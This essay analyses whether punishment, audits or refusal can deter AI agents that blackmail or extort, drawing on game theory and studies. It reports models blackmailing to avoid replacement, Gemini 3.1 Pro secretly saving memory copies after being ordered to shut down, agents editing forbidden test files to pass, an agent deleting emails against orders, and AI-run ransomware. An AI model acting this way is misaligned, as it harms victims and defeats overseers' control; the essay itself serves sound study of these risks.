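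The researchers were searching for failures and often adjusted a scenario until a particular model misbehaved. We therefore can't use the rates to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, or to judge which developer's models are safest. The absence of blackmail from the four main findings also doesn't show that newer models no longer attempt it.

### Do the models know it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic researchers checked this by suppressing the internal signals that represent test recognition in Sonnet 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that the model's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 percent.

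That result is worrying but limited. Seven percent is still well below the rate for older models in similar tests. Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that was trained on near-copies of the scenario, so it had unusually good reasons to recognise it. Running the same experiment on Opus 4.5 would be more informative about whether the better training methods make a model behave well even when it doesn't think it is being observed.

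Recognizing a test might also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody real will be hurt. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether recognizing a test affected its behavior. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

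### The software maintainer

In February 2026, outside any laboratory, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a long post attacking Scott Shambaugh because he had rejected its code. Shambaugh was a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. The post accused him of prejudice and of "gatekeeping", a word quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

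The Shamblog later published an account by the agent's operator, who stayed anonymous. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually answered its questions with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

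In a short file describing its personality, the agent was instructed to have strong opinions, think of itself as a "scientific programming God" and never stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly for being so tame, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave. It is unclear who wrote parts of the file, because the agent could edit it and the operator did not remember when some of the lines appeared.

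Shambaugh put the probability that the agent acted without direction at 75 percent, that its operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 percent, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5 percent. The speed of the work, the factual errors and an unbroken 59 hours of activity all point towards the agent acting on its own. But the main witness is anonymous, and nobody has published the full activity logs. 404 Media also warned that people were overhyping such agents, citing a social network for AI agents where much of the activity was clearly human. Shambaugh's 75 percent seems about right, though perhaps slightly high.

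If the agent did act alone, the attack took it almost no effort and carried almost no risk. The agent wrote faster than a person could have, and the first penalty was a mild rebuke. In the model, both k and sF were close to zero, so even a small chance that a maintainer would give in could have made the attempt worthwhile. The operator had more to lose than the agent, but anonymity protected the operator too.

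Chatbots had made threats before. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Few people worried, because it had no way to do any of this. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, had a website and an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, which were enough to do Shambaugh some harm.

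### Criminals with AI agents

The evidence is much firmer for criminals who use AI as a tool. Sysdig described the JadePuffer attack as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", and early coverage went further, reporting that no human had overseen it. Sysdig's Michael Clark then corrected this, saying that a person had chosen the victim and prepared the attack, according to HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*.

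The agent carried out the attack competently but never saved the key needed to unlock the data, according to *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026). The victim could not have recovered anything by paying. A gang that hopes to collect from other victims has good reason to avoid this mistake, since victims who hear that payment is useless will stop paying. If agents often make it, they will lower q for all extortionists, including those who keep their keys.

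Nobody outside the operation knows which model carried out the JadePuffer attack. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the case, reports that the Microsoft researcher Jeff McDonald suspected a freely downloadable model without safety training, because in his experience the leading developers' safeguards work well. Sysdig could neither confirm this nor rule it out. If McDonald was right, better training at Anthropic would not have protected JadePuffer's victim.

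McDonald also warned that an attacker's budget, rather than effort, would now limit the number of campaigns, and that thousands or tens of thousands might run at once. Clark's correction makes this less likely for now, because a criminal who has to pick each victim, rent the servers and find a password can't run ten thousand attacks at once, however cheap the agent is. Still, each of those jobs looks easier to automate than the break-in, and Clark expected more victims because agents cost so little to run.

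Later in July, JadePuffer returned with software built to destroy the files of AI models, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. In November, the security firm Bitdefender described an attack on European schools carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, called it the first such hybrid attack the firm had investigated.

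### An AI acting for itself

An AI that extorts for its own purposes, with no owner able to stop it, has been predicted but not observed. In the closest real incidents, either the AI's owner could still stop it or the AI made no demand. Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes two incidents from early 2026 as AI going rogue. An agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her orders to stop. A Chinese agent reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Neither agent is reported to have demanded anything, and Yue was able to shut hers down.

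If the reports are accurate, the second incident is more relevant here, because an agent that can get money by mining cryptocurrency has less need to extort it. A hospital that refuses to pay such an agent cuts off only one of the agent's sources of income.

Simulations show some of the other pieces. Lynch and colleagues built a scenario around the MJ Rathbun case in which the operator tells the agent to finish its work and shut down. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been instructed to comply gracefully, first copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make their own copies. When the operator told it to remove what it had posted, it took down the visible request and secretly saved another copy. Saving memory files does not keep a model running, so the agent would still have needed somebody else's computers to go on working. It also made no threat, although it had an operator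 to threaten and was about to lose everything it was trying to preserve.

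## Can a coercive AI be deterred by punishment?

Fear of arrest probably did more than refusal to end professional ransom kidnapping in the United States. If punishment worked as well on a coercive AI, it could replace refusal, because victims could give in without encouraging more threats.

But punishment deters only under certain conditions. Somebody has to identify the offender. The offender has to value something that others can take away and believe there is a real chance of losing it. The loss also has to depend on the act, so that an offender who holds back keeps what it values. A human kidnapper with a life outside prison usually meets these conditions, but the AI agent that wrote to the hospital in June might meet none of them.

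### An AI with nothing left to lose

Suppose a developer will certainly replace an AI on Friday, and the AI values continued operation at 100 and replacement at zero. The AI could threaten to publish an engineer's secrets unless he cancels the replacement, and it estimates a 30 percent chance of success. If the threat fails, the developer shuts the AI down as planned. The threat therefore has an expected value of 30, while doing nothing is worth zero. Warning the AI that blackmail will lead to shutdown adds no penalty, because the developer will shut it down even if it does nothing.

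This is a problem of marginal deterrence. A punishment discourages an act only if it leaves the offender worse off than holding back would. If the penalty for stealing either a lamb or a sheep is hanging, it gives a thief no reason to take only the lamb.

Whether punishment can deter the AI depends largely on how certain its replacement is. Suppose instead that the developer hasn't decided whether to replace it, and that the AI is certain to survive if its threat succeeds and certain to be shut down if it fails.

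| Chance of replacement if the AI does nothing | Value of doing nothing | Value of making the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 |

In this case, the prospect of shutdown deters the AI only if behaving well gives it a better than 30 percent chance of surviving. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for an AI that can either comply with humans or confront them. The threshold depends partly on the probability of shutdown and on how heavily the AI discounts the future. In that model, a misaligned AI with almost any goal would try to avoid shutdown.

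A developer could keep a further penalty in reserve. In the original example, a failed threat would have to cost the AI another 43 or so, since a 70 percent chance of losing 43 roughly cancels a 30 percent chance of gaining 100. A developer that normally archives retired models, for instance, could announce that it will delete any model that resorts to blackmail. This works only if the AI values its place in the archive at 43 or more, and nobody knows how to check that. (Paying AIs for their work would give them something else to lose.)

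### Finding the offender and something to take away

The hospital director's more basic problem is knowing whom to punish. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because at least one of these AIs has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs point to an agent that nobody claims, and some of the others no longer exist.

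Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways to identify an AI agent. Thin identity links the agent to the person responsible for it. Thick identity picks out the AI that made the decision, as a lasting entity with reasonably consistent goals. Thick identity is much harder to establish, and without it a court can fine the person responsible but can't punish the AI.

Even a correctly identified agent may escape punishment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that if a court punishes one agent's ID, a new instance can commit the same crime under another ID. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to a phoenix company, which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under a new name.

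Punishment can sometimes work even on an AI that can copy itself. If the AI cares about a goal that its copies share, deleting the copy that sent the letter barely sets back that goal, but seizing the money and computing power that all the copies depend on could set it back a great deal. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, owned by people and run by AIs. An AI would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend money for the company. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, since any other AI might waste the company's assets or get it sued. Over time, each company should come to behave like a single agent that a court can identify and fine.

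They don't expect enough AIs to join voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. That might work for agents whose owners want to do legitimate business, but an AI that already runs on stolen computers has little reason to register. The proposal would therefore help least with an AI that nobody controls.

An AI may also care more about an outcome than about its own survival. The model that threatened Kyle had the goal of serving American interests. Suppose such a system values a change of policy at 100 and its own operation at 5. If its threat wins the new policy and people then shut it down, it gains 100 and loses only 5. It resembles a kidnapper who is prepared to die for the cause. Reversing the policy would take away the 100, and if the AI is sure that people will do this, it has nothing to gain from the threat. This is again deterrence by denial, except that people refuse the demand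 after first giving in to it.

Finally, many agents keep no memory between jobs, so punishing one won't deter the others unless somebody tells them about it or retrains the model. Retraining can change how later copies behave, but it is closer to repair than to deterrence, because it works whether or not the model wanted to avoid it.

### Do models respond to the chance of an audit?

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether the prospect of detection reduces blackmail. It used three 2025 models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Each faced deactivation and had an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. In the instructions, the researchers told the model that there was a 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95 percent chance that somebody would audit its actions.

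As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models discussed the probability more in their written reasoning. In other versions, the researchers said that others would be harmed, through either layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other instances of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but neither changed the rate of harmful behaviour consistently across the models. The researchers concluded that self-preservation outweighed these consequences.

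The effect of the audits is surprising, because a model facing deactivation is in much the same position as the AI with nothing left to lose. Perhaps the models expected some further penalty, or cared about something besides staying in operation. But an audit could also discourage blackmail without any punishment, because an auditor who discovers the blackmail can reinstate the deactivation. A likely audit would then lower q, the chance that the threat succeeds, and leave the expected punishment, sF, unchanged.

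Or the instruction may simply have reminded the models to behave. A reminder should work about as well at 5 percent as at 95, so the gradual decline is evidence against this explanation. It doesn't rule it out, though, because a larger number may be a stronger reminder.

The models may also have taken talk of audits as a sign that they were being tested. To check this, the researchers told them outright that the scenario was an evaluation. Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell to about the level it showed under a high audit probability, R1's fell somewhat, and Opus 4's hardly changed. Suspicion of a test could therefore explain Sonnet 4's response to audits, but probably not Opus 4's. Opus 4 seems to have responded to the audit itself, but it is unclear whether it expected to be punished or expected the blackmail to fail.

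### Newer models and the auditor

These models are now old, and later ones differ widely from each other. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 follow-up to Anthropic's blackmail tests, tested 22 models. In some runs the instructions said that a compliance team would review the model's actions, in others that no human would, and in others they didn't mention review. Five recent Claude and GPT models misbehaved in at most 1 percent of runs under every condition, so the prospect of review could make little difference to them. At least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the scenario as a test. Two other recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, resorted to blackmail in 95 and 99 percent of runs respectively when the instructions didn't mention review.

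Among the models that still used blackmail, the threat of review had uneven effects. GPT-4.1 used blackmail in 71 percent of runs when it expected a review and 95 percent when it expected none. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 94 and 98 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked confidential documents in 65 percent of runs when it expected a review and 87 percent when it expected none, but in only 54 percent when the instructions didn't mention review, so the first two figures don't show that review deterred it. According to the follow-up, a model may also treat the mention of a compliance team as an instruction to behave safely. An explicit safety instruction cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate to 9 percent, compared with 71 percent when it expected a review.

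In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found something similar when they studied cheating instead of blackmail. They gave AI agents 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. In half the runs, they warned the agent in its instructions that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

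Across the five models in the planned experiment, the warning had no statistically significant effect once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. But this average conceals large differences:

| Model | Cheated without the warning | Cheated with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
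| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% |

The reasons that models gave for behaving well were a poor guide to what would deter them. In a separate set of questions, Ozer and Nti asked models to imagine having human impulses and then offered them dishonest shortcuts. GPT-5.6 refused all 100 times, giving moral reasons for 88 refusals and fear of consequences for none. DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes said they refused mainly because they might be caught or lose standing. Yet GPT-5.6 cheated less when it expected an auditor, while DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as much as before.

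Threatening shutdown made no difference either. The three models that cheated in the planned experiment did so in 67 percent of runs under threat of shutdown and 68 percent under no pressure. The threat was meant to put the agents under stress and wasn't a penalty for cheating, so this doesn't test punishment directly. But if these models valued continued operation highly, the threat would probably have had some effect.

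The cheating stopped in all 280 additional runs when Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over the tests, and that they should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. Many of the agents had apparently been unsure which instruction mattered more. For an AI that still follows instructions, a plain prohibition may well be more effective than surveillance. Punishment would matter most for an AI that ignores the prohibition, as some of these models did. The instructions prohibited every agent from editing the test file, yet Qwen edited it in 18 of its 120 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9. In *From 8B to Frontier*, DeepSeek V3.2 still resorted to blackmail in 73 percent of runs after an explicit safety instruction. But in the same tests, these three models also hardly responded to the prospect of review, so there is little reason to hope that punishment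 would work where a prohibition fails.

Language models also might not weigh the harm a threat would do them. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspected that pointless threats are rare in the models' training text. If a model responds to the wording of a threat, an announced penalty might influence it even when the penalty can't hurt it, but that effect may not be reliable.

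### When a fine becomes a price

Threatening an AI with a weak penalty can make it less likely to obey a rule than mentioning no penalty. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A new regulation required suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated only the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed in only 34 percent of trials. When they instead said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it obeyed in every trial.

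Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of a daycare fine for late pickups. More parents came late once the fine was introduced, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Five of the 12 models obeyed every time despite the small fine. But if a government announced a modest, rarely enforced penalty for extortion by AI agents, some models might extort more than if it had banned extortion without a penalty.

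Evidence of enforcement worked better. With a weaker wording of the rule and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 percent of trials, but in 92 percent when it was told that another company had paid a fine. Under the same wording and fine, an employee's urgent request with a deadline cut compliance to 9 percent or less in every model. An AI with only until Friday to stop its replacement would be under similar time pressure, so tests without a deadline may overstate how well penalties work.

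The fine in this experiment fell on the company, and the agent had no money of its own. The agent took the fine into account because its job was to save the company money.

### Punishing the AI, its operator or its developer

Legal scholars have mostly debated crimes by AI for which no person is to blame. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) give the example of a trading program that is told only to make a profit and learns on its own that market manipulation is the most profitable strategy. Its owner neither intended the crime nor could have foreseen it, and blaming the program is pointless because it has no moral understanding. But Nerantzi and Sartor argue that a program that weighs gains and losses can still be deterred, because it will count a sanction as a loss.

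In their example, a trading program earns 2 units by trading honestly. Manipulating the market earns 10 if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, and the chance of detection is 20 percent. Manipulation therefore earns 9.6 on average, so the program chooses it. If detected manipulation also brings a sanction of 100, the average becomes a loss of 10.4, and the program trades honestly. Any sanction above 38 would have been enough. But if the chance of detection falls to 5 percent, manipulation earns an average of 4.9 even with the sanction of 100, and the program manipulates the market again. Deterring an agent that is hard to trace would therefore take a much larger penalty.

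It is less clear why the fine would deter an AI. It deters Nerantzi and Sartor's program because the designers gave the program the goal of making money for its user and the ability to count expected sanctions as losses. Nerantzi and Sartor would require anyone who deploys such agents to build in either this kind of mechanism or one that makes the agent treat the law as binding. The plan works for an AI with the goals its designers chose, but a misaligned AI has other goals, and a fine may be irrelevant to them.

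If designers can choose an AI's goals, they could build one that never uses blackmail. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that law-abiding agents are feasible, but see advantages in an agent that treats penalties as costs. It needs only one method of calculation, and it can break a contract and pay damages when that leaves everybody better off. These are good reasons to build a trading program this way, but they are much weaker for blackmail, since few people want an AI that commits it whenever the benefits are large enough. An agent that accepted the law as an obligation would also comply without sanctions, which *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns would be difficult to design. The paper considers many possible sanctions, including confiscating an agent's assets, altering it and destroying it.

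*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) examines whether courts should convict AIs directly. It begins with an art project, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. Abbott and Sarch think that punishing an AI could deter crimes and express society's condemnation of them. They also think it need not violate the basic principles of criminal law, which already allows courts to convict corporations.

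Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject the idea of punishing AI, because convicting machines could muddle the meaning of guilt, harm innocent people connected with the machine, and encourage claims that AIs should have legal rights. They expect modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, to bring most of the benefits with less disruption. They wrote in 2019, before AI agents could discuss the probability of an audit, and may have underestimated how much some of them can be deterred. The problems that worried them remain. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project now holds that AI agents can be deterred but that only the people behind them should be eligible for punishment.

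Punishing people works well when a criminal uses AI as a tool, if the police can find the criminal. It also gives the owner of an ordinary agent a reason to supervise it. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun left it running for six days after it attacked Scott Shambaugh, and might have acted sooner if anyone could have sued. But the operator was anonymous, so the first step would have been to link the agent to the person running it, which is called establishing a thin identity.

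Arbel and colleagues argue that holding people liable isn't enough. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart, which may have had no way of knowing the employee's plans. Similarly, an owner can't watch every decision an agent makes without losing most of the benefit of having one.

A fine on the owner influences the agent only if the agent cares about the owner's losses, as the purchasing assistants did. An AI blackmailing its developer to avoid replacement has no obvious reason to care if a court later fines that developer. The fine may still be worthwhile because it gives developers a reason to test and train their models more carefully before release. That would reduce the number of coercive AIs, but it wouldn't deter the ones that already exist.

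### Is it wrong to threaten an AI?

Nerantzi and Sartor hold that AI agents have no moral rights, so they can recommend any sanction that works. They reject this approach for people, citing Hegel's complaint that punishing humans purely as a deterrent treats them like dogs. If some AI systems turn out to have interests, his complaint applies to them too.

Human offenders are entitled to punishment that is humane, proportionate to the offence, and suited to what they understood at the time. An AI's claim to such treatment may be even stronger, because people would have created it, shaped its goals, put it to work without its consent and given it no way to leave, and would then be threatening it for resisting. Marginal deterrence conflicts with these limits, because the more hopeless an AI's position is, the worse the extra penalty has to be to deter it.

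Nobody knows whether any current AI system has interests. Arbel and colleagues present their case for sanctions as purely practical and independent of whether AIs are conscious. That is reasonable for explaining what would change an AI's behaviour, but whether a particular sanction is right may still depend on whether the AI can suffer from it.

Punishment also raises a practical worry, because a penalty that people would carry out only to deter is itself a threat in Schelling's sense. An AI could respond as governments respond to kidnappers, by committing never to give in. If people had also committed to punishing it, they would then have to do so even though it helped nobody, and a powerful AI might have threats of its own to carry out.

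This worry doesn't apply to every consequence of bad behaviour. Shutting down an AI that blackmails people protects its next victim, so it would be worth doing even if it deterred nobody. A developer that announces this in advance is reporting its plans, like a country that says it will fight if attacked. The same goes for closer monitoring, or for taking away an agent's access to email. Deactivating other instances that had done nothing wrong, just to pressure the one that had, would be much closer to taking hostages. In the ICML experiment, the prospect of such deactivations had no consistent effect.

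## Does refusal deter an AI that makes only one demand?

Punishment is unlikely to deter an AI that has little to lose or that nobody can identify, so the hospital's director may be able to deter it only by refusing. But refusing usually does more harm at the time than paying, and it makes up for that harm only by preventing later demands.

Suppose refusing the AI agent's demand in June would do the hospital 10 units of harm, because the agent would publish the patient records, and conceding would do 4. If conceding would lead to three more demands, each doing another 4 units of harm, the total would be 16, and the director should refuse. If the agent will never make another demand, conceding does 4 units of harm and refusing still does 10, so the director should concede, and an agent that foresees this will make the demand.

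With these numbers, refusing leads to a smaller loss only if a concession would bring more than 1.5 further demands on average. If each concession has the same chance of bringing another demand, that chance must be above 60 percent.

The arithmetic also depends on one refusal being enough to stop the demands. The director may know that more demands are coming and still be unable to stop them by refusing once.

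### The chain-store paradox

In the 1970s, the economist Reinhard Selten illustrated the difficulty with a chain store that has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the chain can fight it with ruinous price cuts or share the market, and sharing is more profitable for the chain. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest.

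Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain why this fails if everybody knows what everybody else stands to gain. In the last town there are no later rivals to frighten, so the chain will share the market, and the rival, knowing this, will enter. In the second-to-last town, fighting can't change what happens in the last one, so the chain will share that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. By the same reasoning, as Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, even a rival that has watched the chain fight everyone so far should expect it to share the market next time.

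If the hospital is in the chain's place and faces exactly four demands, it will concede to the fourth, because it would lose 4 by conceding and 10 by refusing, and there are no later demands to deter. The extortionist knows this, so refusing the third demand would not prevent the fourth, and the hospital might as well concede to the third. It concedes to the second and first for the same reason and loses 16 in total. It would have lost only 10 if refusing the first demand could have prevented the others.

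### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Real companies do seem to scare off competitors. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that price wars over Folger's coffee in the eastern United States may have helped keep its maker out of New York City. They, like Kreps and Wilson, explain this deterrence by dropping the assumption that rivals are certain about the chain store.

Kreps and Wilson suppose a small chance that the chain prefers fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because sharing even once would reveal that it was ordinary, and every later rival would enter. Early rivals expect a fight and stay away. Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result by letting rivals suspect that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) describes a later result by Fudenberg and Levine, in which this kind of doubt gives a sufficiently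 patient defender the best outcome it could hope for.

In the hospital's case, the extortionist is unsure whether the victim always refuses. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an extortionist with n demands left, including the present one, holds back if the probability that the victim always refuses is above (1 − q*)ⁿ, where q* is the concession rate at which a demand breaks even.

| Coercer | q* | Chance of a victim who always refuses that deters a single demand | Demands left before a 1-in-1,000 chance deters |
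|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Wilson's illustration | 0.50 | above 50% | 10 |
| The invented kidnapper | 0.43 | above 57% | 13 |
| The invented coercer with almost no costs | 0.01 | above 99% | 688 |

Reputation therefore works worst against a coercer whose threats are cheap to make and who will make only one. (The formula assumes that a concession costs the victim more than the extra harm from refusing. The hospital's figures are 4 and 6, so the director would need a longer run of demands ahead to make an early refusal worthwhile.)

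However, each rival in Selten's story also makes only one decision. The chain's reputation deters them because the chain has more rivals to face. Kreps and Wilson get the same result whether one rival keeps coming back or a different one appears each time. So a reputation for refusing can deter even an AI that will make only one demand, if the AI knows how the victim treated earlier coercers and the victim expects to face more of them. A health ministry responsible for 500 hospitals will probably face a second AI, though a single hospital may never do so.

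An AI that knows refusal would hurt the ministry might still decide against making a demand. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with noticing that a reputation can survive even when every rival knows the chain is ordinary, as long as the rivals aren't sure that the others know it. The chain may then fight to maintain that uncertainty.

### Would a one-shot AI keep its word?

Extortionists have reputations too, and a gang that expects more victims protects its reputation by carrying out its threats. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó modelled a corrupt judge who gains from a reputation for giving unfairly harsh sentences to defendants who don't bribe her. She would gain nothing from giving such a sentence in her last case before retirement.

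Shavell and Spier (1996), in *Threats without Binding Commitment*, analyzed threats by someone who cannot commit to carrying out the threat after a refusal or to dropping it after a payment. If publishing the records would leave the agent worse off, it won't publish them, and a director who knows this pays nothing. If the agent would gain from publishing, perhaps because it has a buyer, it will publish even after the last payment, so paying is pointless. The director pays only if the agent would gain from publishing and the demands can continue without a fixed end, because the agent then holds off publishing in the hope of another payment.

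This is a good argument for refusing a one-off demand, but the agent may not behave as the model assumes. It could commit itself to the threat by scheduling the publication on a computer it no longer controls. It might also do harm without calculating what it would gain, as MJ Rathbun perhaps did.

The director therefore has to guess how likely the agent is to publish after a refusal and after a concession. Conceding costs 4 and publication costs 10, so conceding is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of publication by more than 40 percentage points. If the agent would certainly publish after a refusal but only one time in five after a concession, the director should concede. If it would publish half the time after a refusal and still one time in five after a concession, the director should refuse, even though the hospital will never get another demand.

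Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, studied when a ransomware gang should return a paying victim's files, given that helping victims unlock them takes work. In one version of their model, nobody pays the gang again after it breaks a single promise. If returning the files costs 1 percent of the highest value any victim would place on them, the gang should return them as long as it cares at least 2 percent as much about the next period's income as about today's. An AI that makes only one demand doesn't care about later ransoms, so it would not return the files.

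In another version, victims can't tell gangs apart, so no gang has a reason to return files. Its own honesty barely affects what victims expect. AI agents could end up in the same position. A victim who can't identify the agent behind a letter has to judge it by what agents in general have done, including the JadePuffer agent's failure to save its victim's key.

Even gangs with reputations to protect break their promises. LockBit kept data that victims had paid it to delete, and some of its unlocking tools failed, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. After an attack on a children's hospital in 2022, LockBit apologised, supplied the key for free and said it had expelled the attacker, but the attacker stayed and built 127 more attacks. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* finds that reputation is critical for gangs that only lock files, but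 not for gangs that can also sell the data.

Paying such people can still be better than not paying. The insurer Resilience found that paying to keep data private failed for 30 to 40 percent of the policyholders who tried it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*). If all of those who paid would otherwise have suffered a leak, paying lowered the risk by 60 to 70 percentage points, more than the 40 the hospital would need. If many of them would have avoided a leak without paying, paying achieved much less.

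A one-shot AI might also keep a promise because breaking it would take effort. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models an attacker who, after receiving a ransom, can either release the data or delete it, each at a different cost. Without a reputation to protect, the attacker would choose the option with the lower cost. An AI that has locked the hospital's files saves effort by disappearing with the money. But the AI that threatened to expose Kyle's affair gains nothing by exposing him after he cancels the wipe, and might get the wipe reinstated. Kyle has more reason to worry that it will keep the secret and make another demand, though an AI that did so would not be a one-shot coercer.

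Future AI systems may be able to make more believable promises than LockBit could. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) considers AI agents running inside secure hardware that lets outsiders check which program is running and that it deletes what it was meant to delete. Such an agent could commit to forgetting something, which people can't do. But to prove it had deleted stolen records, it would have to show that no copy existed outside the hardware, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. If the proof did work, victims would find conceding more attractive and a policy of refusal harder to keep.

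### Is the AI really making only one demand?

The agent that wrote in June may send one letter and then shut down for good. Its demand could still be one of many if other AI systems learn how the director answered.

Copies of the same model will often behave alike in similar situations. If they share a memory, news of a concession can reach all of them at once. Suppose the news makes each of 1,000 copies 0.15 percentage points more likely to send a similar letter. That adds 1.5 demands on average, the number at which refusing and conceding cost the same. But most would go to other hospitals, so the director has little reason to count them. The victims in Cartwright and Cartwright's model, who are each attacked only once, also ignore later victims. A government or an insurer that bears every hospital's losses would count all the added demands.

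Copies of an AI that share no memory can't learn from a refusal that another copy received, and some might avoid learning on purpose. Schlegel and Sun argue that an agent that credibly forgets past offers can't use its reputation to support a threat. Forgetting would also keep the victim's reputation for refusing from deterring the agent, because a coercer that has erased every record of past refusals has no reason to expect another.

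A deal with one copy of an AI may not bind the other copies. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but according to Coveware, a separate criminal group had kept samples of it and the victims' names. If several copies of an AI each hold the hospital's records, a director who pays one could face the same problem with each of the others.

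Successor models, including those from other developers, could learn of the director's answer from their training text. If models pick up bad behaviour from stories about AIs, as Kutasov and colleagues think, they may also learn how such incidents ended. Shambaugh stood firm against the AI agent MJ Rathbun and described the episode in public, so any developer could use his account for training. This might make a later model less likely to try the same thing, but that is only a guess. The model might just as easily learn that this is how AI agents treat people who reject their code.

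Learning of this kind is also slow and incomplete. A model that can't search the web has no information about events after its training. A hospital that pays a ransom quietly leaves no public record, so the text available to models may make victims seem more likely to refuse than they are. This bias would help deterrence, at least until agents started to keep their own records.

An AI comes closest to making a one-time demand if it is the only system of its kind and would have nothing more to ask for once the demand was met. For example, it might demand that its developer move it to computers that people can't switch off. There may then be no later demand for refusal to deter, so any reason to refuse has to come from the demand itself.

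### What can make a single threat unprofitable?

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists the features of a situation that make extortion work. They include what each side stands to gain and lose, what the outcome signals to others, how well each side can predict the other, whether either can commit itself, whether the victim can retaliate, and how many agents are involved. The signals matter mainly because of later threats, but the other factors can affect even a threat that nobody will repeat.

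In his example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If making the demand is free, her break-even concession rate is 500/1,500, or 33 percent. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, carrying out the threat costs her $2,500 and her break-even rate rises to 71 percent. This works without later rounds, but Alice has to believe Bob and care about the $2,000.

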